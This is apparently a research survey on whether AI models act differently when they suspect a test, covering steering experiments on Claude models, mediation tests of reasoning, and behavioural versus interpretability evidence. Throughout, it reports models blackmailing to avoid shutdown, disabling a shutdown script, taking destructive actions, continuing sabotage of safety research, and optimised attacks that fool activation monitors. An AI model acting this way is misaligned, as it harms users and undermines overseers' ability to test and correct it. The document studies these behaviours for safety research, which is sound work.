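Nobody knows how Claude would have acted if it had believed the honeypots were real, so nobody can check whether inhibition correctly reveals that behaviour. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently under evaluation and in ordinary use. The model writes type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds, under evaluation but not in ordinary use (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, 2026). When Hua, Qin and colleagues steered the model towards ordinary use, it wrote fewer type hints, which they knew was the correct result.

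This also helps with the objection about ethics, because a loss of ethics cannot explain why type hints, which have no moral content, became rarer. The steering might still have weakened ethics as a side effect, which a count of type hints would not reveal. Because the researchers created the link between evaluation and behaviour, the experiment can't show that Claude has a similar link.

Donnelly and colleagues built another model of this kind from Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing AI models that add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are under evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing evaluation, so that the symbol would reveal suspicion the model did not put into words.

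They tried to reduce the suspicion in two ways. One was to state in the prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation. The other was to steer the model towards ordinary use with a vector taken from Hua, Qin and colleagues. These are the percentages of answers that contained the sign:

| Prompts | No change | Told it is not an evaluation | Steered towards ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 99.7 | 0.1 | 90.6 |
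| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 0.5 | 79.1 |
| Harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Steering removed nearly all signs of suspicion where there were few to begin with. On MMLU, nine out of ten answers still showed suspicion after steering, although a single statement in the prompt removed almost all signs of it. Steering can evidently leave most of the suspicion in place when a prompt looks very much like a test. So when steering does not change Claude's behaviour, that may be because the suspicion is still there.

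This model's suspicion may not be the kind that matters for Claude. The sign appeared mostly on prompts that looked like exam questions, and it correlated slightly negatively (−0.09) with the original model's remarks that a request seemed designed to test its behaviour. On two agentic tests, which are closer to honeypots, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of answers, even when the model was told in the prompt that this was an evaluation.

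The vector that worked best for steering predicted the sign no better than guessing on three of four sets of prompts, when read at the position in the text where probes worked best. Donnelly and colleagues found no reliable readout.

### Changing the written reasoning

Experimenters can also alter suspicion in a model's written reasoning, where they can read exactly what they are changing. Donnelly and colleagues cite Schoen and colleagues (2025), who inserted or removed reasoning about being evaluated and found that this changed how often models took covert actions.

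This method does not rely on a vector whose meaning is uncertain, and it directly tests whether voicing suspicion affects behaviour. But it cannot remove a suspicion that the model never wrote down. Inserted text can also introduce ideas other than suspicion. For example, "this may be a test of my honesty" mentions honesty as well as a test, so a fair control would mention honesty without the test.

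Other studies that Donnelly and colleagues cite found weaker or less consistent effects. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted and removed statements of suspicion about being tested in open-weight reasoning models, and this had at most small effects on the models' answers. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) steered models' awareness of being tested and found that the effects varied between models in size and direction. A result for one Claude model therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for the next, and Anthropic has repeated its experiment on several Claude models.

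### Inhibition in later Claude models

In its next three experiments, Anthropic set the strength as a fraction of the average length of the model's activations at the middle layer:

| Model | Strength and layers | Misaligned behaviour in audits |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 0.25, middle layer | Rose modestly, and by less with random features |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 0.1, all layers | Rose moderately with one of four vectors |
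| Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 0.1, all layers | Rose moderately with all three vectors |

Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on anything resembling honeypots, yet the model voiced suspicion about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Inhibiting that suspicion changed its behaviour less than it changed Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic infers that suspicion was less prominent in Opus 4.5, though it notes that the vectors and tests differed between the two models. Random features had similar but weaker effects, so steering itself must have caused some of the rise in misaligned behaviour. Inhibiting suspicion did not significantly change the model's scores on questions about laboratory biology, which is some evidence that it did not damage the model's abilities in general.

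Hua suggested steering at several layers and trying to eliminate voiced suspicion, which would give somewhat more confidence that unspoken suspicion was gone too. A commenter replied that steering might stop the model from voicing suspicion by making it less inclined to say controversial things, while the suspicion still influenced it.

Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 lend some support to the commenter. In a blackmail scenario, inhibition nearly eliminated voiced suspicion, but an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, still found unspoken suspicion in a fairly high share of transcripts. This measurement is rough, because Anthropic counted a transcript if any of 50 sampled tokens showed suspicion, and activation oracles performed poorly in Donnelly and colleagues' tests. Opus 4.6 almost never misbehaved in tests of blackmail, research sabotage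 and framing someone for a crime, with or without inhibition, but the oracle's findings suggest that this good behaviour may have depended on suspicion that inhibition failed to remove.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also replaced the random features with vectors made from pairs of neutral sentences, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". These vectors match the suspicion vectors more closely than random features do, because they come from the same procedure. Only one suspicion vector clearly worked, again one that contrasted testing with conversation, and the neutral vectors had much smaller effects than it did.

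For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used vectors for awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The inhibited model still behaved better in the audits than the unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The vector for behaving differently when observed is hard to interpret because its prompts describe a kind of misconduct. Anthropic's earlier defence, that the prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour, therefore does not apply to this vector.

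In both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the largest increases included cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. This may be less worrying than it seems, because wondering about a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognises misuse, as Anthropic suggests. If so, real criminals would also make the model suspect a test, since they send much the same requests as an evaluator posing as a criminal, and the model would refuse them too. Measuring how much suspicion real attempts at misuse arouse would help to test this explanation.

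Anthropic again inhibited the suspicion of being tested in Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and reported "generally limited behavior changes". In a separate experiment, it inhibited the model's awareness that a grader would score its code. The model then became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct or say that it had followed instructions. Its behaviour scores also fell, but Anthropic saw no serious increase in misconduct.

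Anthropic also edited the training prompts to look more like real work. The same habits became less common, but awareness of a grader fell only modestly, so the habits must also depend on other features of the prompts.

Anthropic's analysis of the internals of Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) consists of readouts, mostly from an early version of the model, and includes no inhibition experiment. Opus 5 did very well in behavioural tests. When UK AISI gave it transcripts in which an AI agent had already begun to undermine safety research, it actively continued the undermining in 2 of 1,482 runs (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. But when asked to compare real transcripts with synthetic copies, Opus 5 picked out the real one 95% of the time.

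UK AISI says it cannot be confident that the good result reflects how the model would behave in deployment, because the model may have recognised the test and acted on that without saying so. Repeating the 1,482 runs with the model's suspicion of a test inhibited, and again with a control vector of equal strength, would have tested that possibility directly.

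## Stopping to think before a destructive action

Anthropic has credited a model's restraint to its written reasoning as well as to suspicion of a test. When Claude Mythos Preview works as a coding agent, it can open a thinking block, where it reasons in writing before its next command. Anthropic found that the model was less likely to take a destructive action when it did this first. If the restraint depends on this reasoning, a developer who cuts it to save time or money will make the agent more dangerous.

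Anthropic defines a destructive action as one that is hard or impossible to reverse and that the user has not adequately authorised or has explicitly ruled out. Examples include overwriting another developer's work in a shared project, deleting files without being asked, and changing a live database when the user asked only a diagnostic question.

### Sampling the next step again

Anthropic took transcripts of real internal coding sessions, cut each one just before a destructive action, and had the model continue from there. The model was generally less likely to act destructively when it first deliberated in a thinking block, seemingly because this made the risks more prominent to it. Anthropic gives no rates for this comparison.

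The experiments used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that took destructive actions more often. The released version did so in only 0.3% of runs in a simulated test, so deliberation may affect its behaviour differently.

Every transcript had originally ended in a destructive action, so some improvement was likely even without deliberation. In a related test with the same kind of cut, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively in fewer than half of their new continuations. The useful comparison is therefore between new continuations with and without deliberation.

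Even this comparison can mislead if it pools different transcripts. Suppose a model continues 100 times from a point where the danger is obvious and 100 times from a point where it is hidden:

| Danger | Continuations with thinking | Destructive | Continuations without thinking | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 8 | 20 | 2 |
| Hidden | 20 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Both | 100 | 18 | 100 | 42 |

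Whether or not the model stops to think, it takes the destructive action 10% of the time where the danger is obvious and 50% of the time where it is hidden. Yet thinking appears to reduce the overall rate from 42% to 18%, because obvious danger causes both more thinking and more restraint.

Comparing continuations from the same point avoids this problem. The transcript and the weights are identical, so only the random choice of tokens determines whether the model starts by thinking, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a treatment. Anthropic doesn't say whether it made the comparison this way. The experimenter also has to follow each continuation far enough to catch delayed damage, because a model might think first and still delete the files two steps later.

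### Steering towards calm, frustration and rigour

To find out what controls deliberation, Anthropic steered the model with a large set of vectors. It made emotion vectors from the model's activations on stories whose characters feel a given emotion, and persona vectors from text the model wrote while playing different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

| Vectors | Examples | Deliberation | Destructive actions |
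|---|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotion | frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Rigour | perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The results for emotion were not quite what Anthropic had expected. The company suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and think, much as people in a low mood tend to ruminate.

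The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, and did so in 22% of cases. Amplifying a calm vector made blackmail less common and amplifying despair made it more common, so calm does not make Claude models reckless in general. A push towards acting quickly may matter more for deletions, because a deletion can take one careless command while blackmail takes planning.

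Anthropic measured each effect as the rate when steering towards a vector minus the rate when steering away from it. If these rates were 40% and 25%, the 15-point difference would not show how either compared with the rate in the unsteered model. The difference could also be near zero even when steering has an effect, as with the "unsafe and risky code" feature, where steering in either direction reduced the search for credentials.

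Unsteered transcripts showed a matching pattern. Before destructive commands, the positive emotion vectors were more active, and the negative emotion and rigour vectors less active, than before harmless responses that began with thinking. This suggests that the steering results reflect something in the model's normal behaviour. But the destructive and harmless transcripts also differed in whether the model thought first, so the vectors might predict only whether it thinks, not whether it does harm. Adding harmless commands issued without thinking would help separate these possibilities.

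Anthropic suggests that thinking helps by making risks more prominent, but this explanation also needs more detail. Features related to unsafe actions were often active while Mythos Preview was carrying out those actions. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5 is also aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it performs them. Registering a risk is evidently not enough to stop the model. To help, thinking would have to give the risk more weight or turn up facts that the model had not yet taken into account.

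### Whether deliberation carries the effect

Steering changed both deliberation and destruction, but that doesn't prove that it changed destruction *through* deliberation. It could have changed them separately:

```
steering ----> deliberation ----> destructive action
    |                                    ^
    |                                    |
    +------------------------------------+
```

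A mediator is a variable that passes on part of an effect. To test whether deliberation is a mediator, an experimenter has to steer the model while holding deliberation fixed.

Suppose an unsteered model deliberates in 60% of runs and destroys something in 30%. Steering it towards calm lowers deliberation to 30% and raises destruction to 45%. On one account, deliberation cuts the risk in any run from 60% to 10%, and steering matters only because it makes deliberation rarer. On the other, deliberation has no effect, and steering raises the risk directly. Both accounts fit these figures, but they predict different results if the experimenter opens a thinking block in a random 60% of the steered runs and blocks thinking in the rest:

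| Condition | Destruction if deliberation carries the effect (%) | Destruction if steering acts directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 30 | 30 |
| Steered towards calm | 45 | 45 |
| Steered towards calm, deliberation held at 60% | 30 | 45 |

This test fixes the amount of deliberation but not its content. A calm model might open a thinking block, write that everything looks fine and delete the files. To fix the content as well, the experimenter can reuse reasoning from another run and let the model choose only the command. With D for the rate of destruction, this gives two measures:

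direct effect = D(steering on, original reasoning) − D(steering off, original reasoning)

indirect effect = D(steering off, reasoning written under steering) − D(steering off, original reasoning)

Anthropic reports no test of this kind, so its results support deliberation as a plausible mediator but do not establish that it is one. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by other researchers, uses mediation analysis to examine why steering changes how often a model declines to answer a question. It distinguishes a shift of confidence towards particular answers from a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision.

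### A mediation test on refusals

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, came closest to the full test, although they studied refusals instead of destructive actions. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They steered it away from refusal with a difference of means, as Arditi and colleagues had done with ordinary chat models, and varied the reasoning separately:

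| Steering | Reasoning | Requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Original | 0 |
| On | Original | 39 |
| Off | Written under steering | 48 |
| On | Written under steering | 94 |
| On | None | 70 |

In this model, steering had a direct effect of 39 points that did not pass through the written reasoning and an indirect effect of 48 points that did. The remaining 7 of the 94 points appear only when the model has both the steering and the altered reasoning. The reasoning accounts for 51% of the total effect, or 59% if those 7 points are counted toward it.

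These shares are approximate. The 39% is the best result among the layers tried, and the best layer may differ between conditions. The classifier that judged the replies agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 test replies. Even when the reasoning text was held constant, steering could change how the model processed it, because the researchers steered at every token, including those in the reasoning.

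Steering worked better with no reasoning (70%) than with the original reasoning (39%), so the original reasoning protected some refusals from the steering. The experiment did not test whether the *unsteered* model needs its reasoning to refuse. That would require a sixth condition, with neither steering nor reasoning.

Yang, Meier and colleagues noticed that ethical objections were prominent in the original reasoning but absent from the reasoning written under steering. They did not test whether deleting those objections would make the model comply.

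### Which sentences change the outcome

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested how much single sentences in a model's reasoning affect its final answer. They cut the reasoning just before a chosen sentence and had the model continue 100 times, then did the same with the sentence left in. From the first set, they kept only the continuations whose replacement sentence differed in meaning from the original. They then compared the distributions of final answers in the two sets. They used 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems.

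Sentences that set out a plan, expressed uncertainty or went back on an earlier step changed the answer most. Calculations and recalled facts mattered less. When the researchers instead interrupted the model after each sentence and demanded an answer, calculations mattered most. An earlier plan often determines which calculations follow, so a calculation can supply the answer after the plan has already settled the model's approach. An experimenter who forces a coding agent to act in the middle of its reasoning could similarly overlook the earlier sentence that led to the action.

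Models also tend to restore what an experimenter removes. If the experimenter deletes the sentence "this branch belongs to someone else" from an agent's reasoning, the agent may express the same idea three sentences later, and the deletion will seem to have no effect. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until an idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. It applied this method to four reasoning models in a blackmail scenario similar to the one for Sonnet 4.5.

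Sentences about self-preservation, such as those saying the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four attempts to remove them. Removing them barely changed what the models did (a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect. A reader of the transcripts could easily have taken self-preservation for the cause, because the models gave it as a reason. The result covers only the written reasons, and Macar and colleagues caution that an internal motive might not appear in the text.

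Researchers also tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences into models' reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or a pause. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning had almost no effect. Similar sentences worked much better when the model itself had generated them at that point, and in some cases they eliminated blackmail. Models often ignored or soon overrode text that did not fit their reasoning. Pasting a stock warning into a coding agent's reasoning could therefore fail to prevent deletions, even if the agent's own warnings do prevent them.

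Mediation tests have this problem too, because they give a model reasoning that it wrote under other conditions. If the unsteered model partly ignored the reasoning written under steering, the 48% that Yang, Meier and colleagues measured is too low. However, models do not always ignore altered reasoning. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by editing the models' reasoning about being evaluated.

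Some influences are spread across a model's reasoning, so no single sentence shows them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and selected reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved increasingly long portions of this reasoning to a prompt without the hint. The hinted answer became steadily more common as the portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also found that reasoning could carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning it. Steering towards calm might similarly make many small hesitations rarer. If so, removing one hesitation at a time would show very little.

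### Whether refusals need written reasoning

The most direct way to test whether reasoning is necessary is to turn it off. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) did this with four open models, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. They sampled 32 replies to each prompt with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether most of each set were refusals. The majority result was the same with and without thinking for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. Thinking made three of the models more compliant overall and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, more likely to refuse. It made none of them better at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

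The models evidently did not need written reasoning for most of these decisions. But the percentages cover all prompts, including those the models answered, so the share of refusals that depended on reasoning can be higher. For example, Qwen3-8B refused only about 13% of the harmful prompts. If turning thinking off eliminated refusals on 3% of all the prompts, nearly a quarter of its refusals would have depended on thinking.

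Ri and colleagues also conclude that the outcome rarely changes after the first 20% of the reasoning. They cut each trace at several points, sampled eight final replies from each cut, and measured how much the replies disagreed:

disagreement = 4 × q × (1 − q)

Here q is the share of replies that are refusals. The disagreement measure is 1 when replies split evenly between refusal and compliance and 0 when they all agree. Its average was already below 0.2 at the first cut. However, a trace scores 0 at both cuts if the model always refuses when it is cut at 20% and always complies when it is cut at 100%. Low disagreement therefore shows that the model would answer consistently from a given cut, but later reasoning could still change the answer.

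Their sentence-level test is more informative. They looked for swings, places where the reasoning turned from favouring refusal to favouring compliance or the reverse, and sampled 100 final replies from just before and after each one. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a swing, and 71% to 92% of the swings had no statistically significant effect. With 100 replies on each side, a change from 50% to 60% would usually go undetected, so some of these swings may have had modest effects. Of the swings with a significant effect, 87% to 98% moved the replies in the direction the text suggested. Written deliberation can therefore change these models' decisions, but it rarely does.

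Adding safety text to the reasoning can also make a model refuse more harmful prompts, but it can make the model refuse more harmless ones too. One method Ri and colleagues tested opens the reasoning with a short safety reminder. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut compliance with harmful prompts from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 21.2% to 49.1%.

*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) compared the safety of models' reasoning with that of their final answers. On 313 harmful requests, the two disagreed in 23.6% and 26.2% of cases for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and never for GPT-OSS-20B. In most of these disagreements, the reasoning was unsafe and the answer was safe. These figures are observational, but the researchers also intervened by forcing the reasoning to begin with text that favoured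 compliance.

In Gemma4-8B, this cut the share of traces that recognised the harm and turned away from it to 52.1%, from 89.1%, but the share of safe answers fell only from 99.4% to 97.4%. At least 45% of the requests therefore received a safe answer without such recognition in the reasoning. For this model, recognising harm in writing was usually not necessary for a safe answer.

Deciding whether to delete files in a coding session may depend more on reasoning than refusing a harmful request does. The harm in a request for a weapon is usually clear from the request itself, and a probe could predict these models' refusals fairly well from the first thinking token. But a coding agent may have to work out from earlier commands who owns a file or whether a backup exists.

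Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that models rely more on their written reasoning when a task is hard for them. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, corrupted one step of its reasoning and had it continue from there. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. If this pattern extends to coding agents, preventing them from writing a thinking block at Anthropic's cut points should increase destructive actions most when the danger is hard to work out.

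## Which evidence should decide when the two disagree

Behavioural and mechanistic evidence can seem to point in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned action on 100 honeypot prompts, but took up to nine once Anthropic inhibited its suspicion of being tested. After fail-closed training, Llama3-8B still refused plain harmful requests even without the direction that had once controlled its refusals. These are the main results from the seven cases:

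| Case and claimed mechanism | Behavioural result | Internal result | Controls | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone agents: caution prevents harm | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 62.5% safe and 7.5% unsafe; without the screenshot, 19.2% and 1.0% | None | Same set of moments with and without the screenshot | Fewer unsafe actions can reflect less ability |
| Refusal direction in Llama-3 8B | Refuses 95% of harmful requests | Refuses 1% with the direction removed | Tests of unrelated abilities | The model needs the direction to refuse plainly worded harmful requests |
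| Backup routes after fail-closed training | Harmful answers to 1.6% of jailbreak prompts, averaged over five models | Llama3-8B: 1% harmful answers with all ten known directions removed, 17% with one newly found direction removed | New search for weak points after training | The model can refuse without any of the ten known directions |
| Safety heads in Llama-2 7B | Answers 4% of harmful requests | Answers 64% with one head disabled | Every head in turn; a second way of disabling heads had almost no effect | Disrupting certain heads stops many refusals |
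| Truth probe in Gemma-2-9B: the features it reads drive the answers | Correct on 40% of statements when told to answer incorrectly | Answers changed: 13–27% without shared features, 6% without probe-only ones | Random features (1%), five repeats, new statements | A probe's weights alone do not identify the features that matter |
| Suspicion of a test in Sonnet 4.5 | 0% misaligned actions | 8–9% with the strongest vectors inhibited | Ten random features (0%) | Some good behaviour in these tests depended on whatever the vectors represent |
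| Thinking before acting in Mythos Preview | Fewer destructive actions after thinking; no rates published | Steering that reduced thinking increased destruction | Steering in both directions; no test with thinking held fixed | Thinking is a plausible cause of restraint |

### Four patterns in the results

The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly on the refusal direction. Llama-3 8B refused nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, and almost all of those refusals depended on that one direction. The agreement extends only to prompts like the ones tested. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, notes that Arditi and colleagues first demonstrated the result in English. The safety heads show the same agreement only if flattening a head's attention is a fair way to remove it, because shrinking the head's output to almost nothing left refusals intact.

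Two models looked safe for the wrong reason. AutoGLM 9B avoided most unsafe actions because it rarely did anything relevant. Tang and colleagues showed this with better behavioural scoring alone. Better scoring would not have been enough for Sonnet 4.5, because a model can suspect it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic had to change the model's internals to see how it acted when it was less suspicious.

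After fail-closed training, removing a known direction has almost no effect on refusal because the model can refuse by other means. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, warn that an ablation may have no effect because the representation is spread over many parts of the model, so the result doesn't prove that the structure is absent. The behavioural and mechanistic evidence are compatible here, since the model refuses reliably without depending on any single known direction.

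Other signals, such as the descriptions of graders that Anthropic decoded from Mythos Preview's activations, are readable, but nobody has tested whether behaviour depends on them. The evidence about thinking before destructive commands goes further, since steering changed both the thinking and the destructive behaviour. The truth probe shows why such tests matter, because the features it weighted most heavily were mostly not the ones with the largest effect on answers. In a similar 2021 result cited by Tiwari and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues removed information that probes could read and found that a probe's accuracy need not match the information's importance to the task.

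Sonnet 4.5 is the only one of the seven cases in which a developer has to choose between the two kinds of evidence. The internal result should lower the developer's confidence in the model's clean record, but it does not give a new failure rate. Researchers hold four different positions on how far this reasoning extends.

### Behaviour as the final test

In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped treating the near-complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging work on model internals by *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for a larger goal. For example, if the goal is to stop future models from acting differently under test, a proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that shows it.

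The team's best argument comes from its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them, measuring progress largely by how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations, and later concluded that it had learned little from these measures. It learned more by testing a prediction about behaviour. If autoencoder features were closer to the model's real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them should perform better on unfamiliar data, but for the most part it did not.

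On this view, researchers can trust an internal finding when it predicts something they can check without relying on the interpretation. The claim about the refusal direction met this standard because it predicted that removing the direction would make models answer harmful requests. A feature's label and its effect on other features would be weaker evidence.

The team also argues that researchers should try simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while working through mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected a conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The same kind of test can also refute an innocent explanation, as it did when Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking a software maintainer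 after its summary described him as a real person.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research reaches a similar conclusion by considering how institutions make decisions. In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, he asks what would persuade a company to take an expensive step such as withdrawing a model. He doubts that a suspicious probe reading would be enough, even with good theoretical support, if people could not see what the model had done wrong. Internal methods would still help investigators find an input on which the model plainly misbehaves, or decide between interpretations of misconduct they had already observed. He adds that investigators must not search too hard for such inputs, because enough optimisation might make any model look misaligned.

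This argument is about what will convince people, and a probe's result could be correct without convincing anyone. Greenblatt allows for this, and says that company staff who trust such evidence could use it to adjust their precautions.

The pragmatic position's leading example, the steering of Sonnet 4.5, has weaknesses. Inhibiting evaluation awareness left the model's behaviour unchanged on about nine in ten honeypots, so Google DeepMind overstates the result when it concludes that Anthropic's tests had been "measuring evaluation awareness" instead of alignment. The steering vectors may also have weakened the model's ethics, and the team itself describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty.

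### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue for the opposite emphasis in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and the ability to train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built the system, such as its training data and internal test results.

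The main argument against relying on behavioural evidence alone is that many different internal causes can produce the same outputs. A system can pass a statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased. A developer who knows the test can also train the system to do better on it without correcting that reasoning. And there are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so no finite set of queries can guarantee good behaviour without further assumptions.

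White-box access also helps auditors find failures. An auditor with the weights can calculate which small changes to a prompt push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, whereas an auditor without them has to guess. Researchers have found some of the most effective attacks on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by optimising a prompt against an open model and then reusing it on the closed ones. This fits with Greenblatt's argument, because the search uses the model's internals but ends with a harmful answer that anyone can read.

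Casper and colleagues go further and argue that internal evidence can suggest that a failure is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter conservative and liberal users in different ways. As evidence that it doesn't, black-box tests can only accumulate conversations without such flattery. If no classifier could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was talking to, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

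The logic is sound, but the evidence would be hard to obtain. A capable model that reads "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly carry that information in its activations, because it has to be able to answer questions about the statement. The classifier would succeed, but the auditor would still not know whether the information affected the model's answers. If the classifier failed, a better one might succeed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem.

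*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access, because it yields evidence about the actual system without depending on a theory of how the system works inside. According to the paper, the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. This is true for the inputs the auditor tried, but not for real work that differs from the test in a way the model can detect. The paper also discusses when auditors need stronger access, so its disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mostly about where to start.

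### Stating what an intervention measured

Critics of both camps argue that a successful intervention, like a successful test, may not generalise. Joshi and colleagues point out that edits to a model's knowledge can fail when the question is paraphrased, and that probes can fail on new kinds of data. They ask researchers to name their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. One example is "the average fall in refusals on these 100 requests when this direction is set to zero". "The importance of the refusal mechanism" is too vague to be an estimand.

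Their objection to the pragmatic position is that a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations for success on the proxy that would not carry over to the real goal. Suppose two vectors stop a model from mentioning tests. One reduces its suspicion that it is being tested, and the other only makes it less willing to voice that suspicion. A proxy task that counts mentions would rate them equally, but only the first would show how the model acts when it believes a situation is real.

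Researchers often look for the circuit behind a behaviour by copying activations from one run into another. According to Lin and Liu, a researcher who claims to have found the circuit this way assumes that the chosen components include every relevant path, that the edit does not open a path the model normally leaves unused, and that the behavioural measure captures the property of interest. The last assumption is doubtful for the safety heads, because the experimenters counted most replies without a standard refusal phrase as harmful.

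In an audit of ten well-known papers on model internals, Lin and Liu found that none had a section on such assumptions. Eight presented a measure of success, at least in part, as if it established the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the audit does not show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but this adds little because the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and could not have found a section in the main text.

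Behavioural results also depend on assumptions. Tang and colleagues took 200 actions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had already proposed and rescored them under a rule that lets an agent act without asking when the user's instruction gives enough authority. The share of the same actions judged unsafe rose from 7.5% to 34.0%. A claim that an agent is 92.5% harmless is therefore hard to interpret without the rule that defines harm.

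### Whether safety has stable parts

A more radical doubt is that there may be no stable mechanism to find. Philosophers of mind have long debated a similar idea, *multiple realisability*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* defines as the thesis that many distinct physical kinds can realise a single mental kind. If different physical states can all realise pain, to take the usual example, then pain can't be identical to one type of brain state. By analogy, if many different patterns of activation can produce a refusal, a developer who finds one of them has not identified what refusal is.

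Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far the evidence can narrow down an explanation. They trained networks small enough to examine exhaustively, including one with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to do this:

- Compute "A or B" and "not both", then check that both are true.
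- Compute "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true.

Both procedures give the right output for all four possible inputs, so behaviour cannot distinguish them. Researchers usually hope that interventions can distinguish them. If a network follows one procedure, changing the neurons that represent an intermediate step should have exactly the same effect on the output as changing that step in the procedure. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate procedures on their XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network. Many separate subsets of neurons also reproduced the network's behaviour without error.

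Larger networks are too big for such a search, so nobody knows whether they allow as many rival explanations. But the result shows that more than one explanation can score perfectly on the same interventional test. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, which is close to Google DeepMind's view. They do not conclude that the search is pointless.

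In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues optimised attacks that made a language model write harmful text while its activations looked harmless to several kinds of monitor. The monitors caught almost none of the harmful text, and the attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. However, an attacker had to search for these unusual activations, so the experiment does not show that a model produces them in ordinary use.

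Philosophers have replied that multiple realisability has limits. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022) argues that what a system has to do restricts what it can be made of, so different realisations are less likely than they seem. Research on language models hints at a similar limit. Joad and colleagues found different directions for 11 kinds of refusal, but their analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that these kinds share a core of features, with additional features that shape the style of each.

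Philosophers also disagree about whether multiple realisability undermines explanation. In *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, Ross responds to Elliott Sober's argument that it does not threaten explanations of a system by its parts. Ross argues that Sober's account leaves out important aspects of the multiple realisability thesis. Ross also links multiple realisability to a kind of causal complexity in biology that does make such explanations difficult.

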